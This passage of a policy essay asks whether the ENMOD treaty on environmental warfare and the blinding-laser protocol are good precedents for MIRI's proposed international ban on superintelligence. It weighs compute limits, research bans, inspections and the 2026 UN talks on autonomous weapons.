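Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection at that rate, the cluster limit would have to drop from 16 chips to about two after two years and less than one after three, so inspectors would soon have reason to check home computers.

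The draft therefore prohibits or controls research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. ENMOD encourages scientific exchange, but parties to this agreement could not publish, teach or fund prohibited AI research.

Such a ban would be harder to check than the limits on hardware, because ideas take up no space and draw no power. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organizations. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes this more feasible than it sounds. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar techniques in the medium-sized training runs that remain legal, since these would suggest secret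 research.

But progress can come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, a gain that would ordinarily take about two years. Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement would fail if an approach to AI that needed far fewer chips succeeded.

### Inspections and vetoes

A party that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit by neutral inspectors. An accused government would have five days to answer an inquiry about a dispute, and the parties would hold a review conference every three years. ENMOD has no equivalent provisions.

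However, an Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and, according to MIRI, would act by unanimous consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block an ENMOD investigation. A veto would do less damage than under ENMOD, because inspectors would already be at the declared facilities and both governments would keep using their own intelligence services. It would matter most for undeclared sites, because a government that meant to cheat would put its chips there.

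If the council confirmed a violation, it could call for sanctions. The draft also allows states to take cyber or military action against a project to build superintelligence, in an emergency or once they have exhausted the alternatives.

The scheme becomes harder to operate the longer governments wait. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether someone is training a new model, but not whether an existing model is helping to design a better one. Scher and colleagues thought this was manageable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. AI has advanced considerably since then. If existing models can now help design better ones, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues warn could be impossible.

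## Whether the comparison with AI holds

As a precedent for AI, ENMOD forms part of an argument by analogy:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, and they agreed to outlaw environmental warfare.
2. They did so before most of the techniques existed.
3. The ban has held.
4. Superintelligence resembles environmental modification in the ways that made the ban possible.
5. Rival powers can therefore agree to outlaw superintelligence before anyone builds it, and can keep to the agreement.

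ENMOD is a counterexample to the claim that states never restrict a weapon until they have seen it used, whether or not AI resembles environmental modification. It is only a partial counterexample, because American crews had already used rainmaking in combat. One counterexample also does not make an AI ban likely, and how far ENMOD supports that prediction depends on how similar the two technologies are.

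### Who uses ENMOD as a precedent

Few writers on AI seem to cite ENMOD. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) are among the few who do. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveys attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Scharre is director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper rates ENMOD as successful because militaries have not developed environmental weapons, even though some would "undoubtedly have military value."

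That rating is generous. Scharre and Lamberth offer no evidence that any military wanted such a weapon after 1976, so the treaty may have restrained nobody. They also write that the US government renounced hostile use of the environment in 1972, but it renounced only climate modification and left rainmaking open. They write about AI on the battlefield and do not propose a ban on superintelligence. They conclude that states probably cannot ban all military AI but may be able to limit particular uses.

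In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists weather weapons among technologies that states delayed or gave up. He writes that treaties ended the Vietnam-era weather control programs. His list also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust," a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states have considered or begun.

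ENMOD could not have ended the cloud seeding, because the last mission flew in July 1972, more than four years before the General Assembly adopted the convention. Publicity is a likelier cause, since the press had just exposed the program, although the timing alone does not prove it. At most, ENMOD discouraged a revival. Weather weapons can stay on Maas's list, because he also counts restraint that came from public pressure or domestic politics, but they are weak evidence for what a treaty can do.

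People who draft AI treaties mostly look to agreements other than ENMOD. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the 1922 treaty that limited the size of navies and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, among others. Drafters who need inspection rules will find none in ENMOD. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a practical reason for studying nuclear treaties, which is that more than a dozen of them require verification, compared with only two major agreements in all other fields of arms control since the Second World War.

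### The blinding-laser protocol

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, and a closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, both cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate.

In the early 1990s, governments worried that armies would soon have lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. In 1995, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol that forbids them to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, or to transfer such lasers to anyone. According to Scharre and Lamberth, many militaries could build these weapons, but none has fielded one.

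This makes the protocol a stronger precedent than ENMOD, because states gave up something they knew how to make. But they did not give up much, since the protocol still permits dazzlers, which put a soldier out of action almost as well by blinding him temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban has lasted partly because it is so narrow. In the title of a 2015 article, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, on whose work they build, called the protocol a "poor precedent" even for a ban on autonomous weapons.

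Supporters of an AI ban could reply that narrow AI, such as software for medical diagnosis, would remain legal as a substitute, just as dazzlers remained legal when blinding lasers were banned. But a government that wanted superintelligence for a lasting advantage over its rivals would not accept diagnostic software as a substitute.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges another limit of the blinding-laser protocol, which is not meant to prevent people from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident. ENMOD has the same gap. To avoid this gap, the draft treaty would commit governments not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

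### Which weapons states will give up

In a 2015 article, the legal scholar Sean Watts examined why some weapons are easier to regulate than others. He used six criteria, which Scharre and Lamberth summarize. Effective weapons are harder to regulate, especially if they give an army unprecedented access to enemy targets. So are weapons that armies have already deployed widely, and weapons whose wounds military hospitals know how to treat. Notoriety makes regulation easier. Novelty can make it easier or harder, since states tried to regulate aerial bombardment when it was new but resisted limits on submarines. Powerful states often try to restrict weapons that might upset the existing order, but Watts thinks they rarely succeed.

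Crootof, who studied only outright bans, lists eight factors that affect whether a ban succeeds. She finds, for example, that states resist giving up a weapon if it is the only way to achieve some goal, and that bans work better when they are narrow and clear. She and Watts both treat the weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important factor.

Weather weapons did well on these criteria. Rainmaking was weak, no army depended on it, and the press had made it notorious. Superintelligence does well on one of them, because nobody has deployed it. But it would be extremely effective if anyone could control it, and might achieve things no other weapon could. The table compares both with blinding lasers and with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

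| | Weather weapons | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | Low for rainmaking, unproven for the rest | Real, but dazzlers do a similar job | High | Possibly decisive, if anyone could control it |
| **Existing use** | Rainmaking, 1967–1972 | None fielded | Limited, according to activists | None |
| **Civilian use** | Rainmaking for farms, hail suppression | Many for lasers in general | Many for the underlying software | Very many for the AI that leads up to it |
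| **Developers** | Mainly governments | Militaries and arms makers | Militaries and private companies | Mainly private companies |
| **Legal limits** | Ban on hostile use above a threshold | Ban on use and transfer | No specific treaty; talks continue | Proposed ban on development |
| **Detectability** | Poor, because altered weather looks natural | Injuries would reveal use | Poor, because software is hard to see from outside | Good for large chip clusters, poor for small ones and for research |

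### Whether ENMOD banned anything useful

The table suggests the objection that states gave up weather weapons because they were ineffective. Maas's general reply to such objections is that when a state abandons a promising technology, people later tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. People also remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. Historians may therefore undercount cases of restraint or mistake the reasons for them.

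Maas's warning about hindsight is sound, but it does not make ENMOD a good precedent, because American officials already had a low opinion of weather weapons in 1974, before the treaty talks began. Techniques for disturbing the ionosphere are the exception. The Pentagon took them seriously, so someone who now dismisses them as science fiction may be making the mistake Maas describes.

### General-purpose technology in private hands

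Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They argue that a pledge of "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas" and more like a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But they add that states did restrict particular products of industry, including poison gas and exploding bullets, without having to limit civilian chemistry.

That reply works better for autonomous weapons than for superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would restrict the general technology itself once it became capable enough, and nobody can say exactly where that point lies. MIRI's draft limits chips and computation instead. Scharre and Lamberth also considered this approach in 2022. To show how it might work, they describe how the US government cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan in 2020 by restricting the use of American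 manufacturing equipment.

Technical limits can go out of date. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on new weapons are more likely to succeed when they address what a weapon is for. ENMOD prohibits hostile use, and the laser protocol prohibits weapons designed to blind. A superintelligence ban cannot depend on purpose, because it has to stop well-meaning developers too. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let the head of a new international agency change its technical limits at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it.

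Private ownership is a separate difficulty. Maas finds that states have more readily abandoned technologies that took a long time to develop, had uncertain benefits and offered no profitable uses along the way. Abandonment was also easier if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Hurricane steering fits most of this description. Maas considers these features weaker or absent in AI, where companies can sell each model while they work on the next. He adds that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated bans on weapons possible. He wants governments to keep restraint available as a backup strategy but does not expect it to be easy.

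A ban is possible even when it affects a large private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that civilian companies make and use, and Scharre and Lamberth count it as generally successful. But chemical companies could give up weapons and keep nearly all their other business, while a ban on AI would require the leading AI companies to stop developing more capable general-purpose models, which are their main product.

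### A weapon that might destroy its maker

Advocates of a ban have a reply to every objection based on the usefulness of superintelligence. The preamble to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* warns that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people." If that is true, it would have no military value, and a government would gain nothing by building it first.

The best parallel with ENMOD is probably the risk to the country using the technology, because American officials in the 1970s also recognized that changing an enemy's climate might ruin their own. But those officials already doubted that the weapons were worth having. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that militaries tend to see AI as "game-changing" and may resist limits for that reason.

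A government can prefer a ban without being certain of disaster. Suppose it values survival twenty times as much as winning the race, and expects its rival to stay out. Racing would then leave it worse off on average if the chance of destruction were more than 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. But if the rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, staying out does little to avert the danger and gives up any chance of winning, so even a government that fears destruction might race. The reply therefore depends on both governments taking the danger seriously and being able to check on each other.

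Fear of a weapon may not be enough to stop governments from building it. They built nuclear weapons and have kept them despite the risk of their own destruction. But a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy while sitting unused in a silo. If MIRI is right, superintelligence would be dangerous as soon as it existed, so nobody could safely keep it in reserve. Governments that accepted this would have less reason to build it than they had to build nuclear weapons.

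### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 talks

Superintelligence does not exist yet, but armies already use AI in weapons, so it may be too late to ban military AI preemptively. How far deployment has gone is unclear. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

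One reply is that states can give up weapons they already have. Scharre and Lamberth report that by 2022, 164 countries had joined the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines and had destroyed or removed more than 53 million of them. But the United States, Russia and China never signed. Another reply is that superintelligence should be easier to ban than autonomous weapons, because no army depends on it. Scharre and Lamberth agree that new technologies are generally easier to ban for this reason, but warn that states hesitate to give up something before they know how useful it is.

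A CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026 tested whether the major powers would accept binding limits on a form of military AI that they want. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. At the opening on 16 November, he called for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

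The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how one draft grew weaker over a week. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, it mentioned only "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions," with no settled legal force. Russia reportedly still objected, and an hour and a half later "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate."

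ABC News confirms that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it more negatively. Activists blamed both Russia and the United States. The evidence against Russia is stronger. Løvold, who writes a newsletter for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, accuses both countries of weakening the text during the week but names only Russia as objecting in the final hours.

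The superpowers wrote the ENMOD text themselves in 1975, and smaller states complained that it was too weak. In 2026 a major power stopped smaller states from getting the strong text they wanted on autonomous weapons. Military value probably explains much of the difference, since Ford gave up little by accepting ENMOD, while autonomous weapons are useful now.

The consensus rule also matters, and an AI treaty could do without it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a majority of a fifteen-member council make most decisions. But a voting rule binds only the states that join. When only 14 countries at a 1995 CCW conference backed a ban on mines, its supporters left the CCW to negotiate separately. Two years later, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty, without the major military powers. A ban on superintelligence could not succeed that way, because it would need the United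 States and China from the start.
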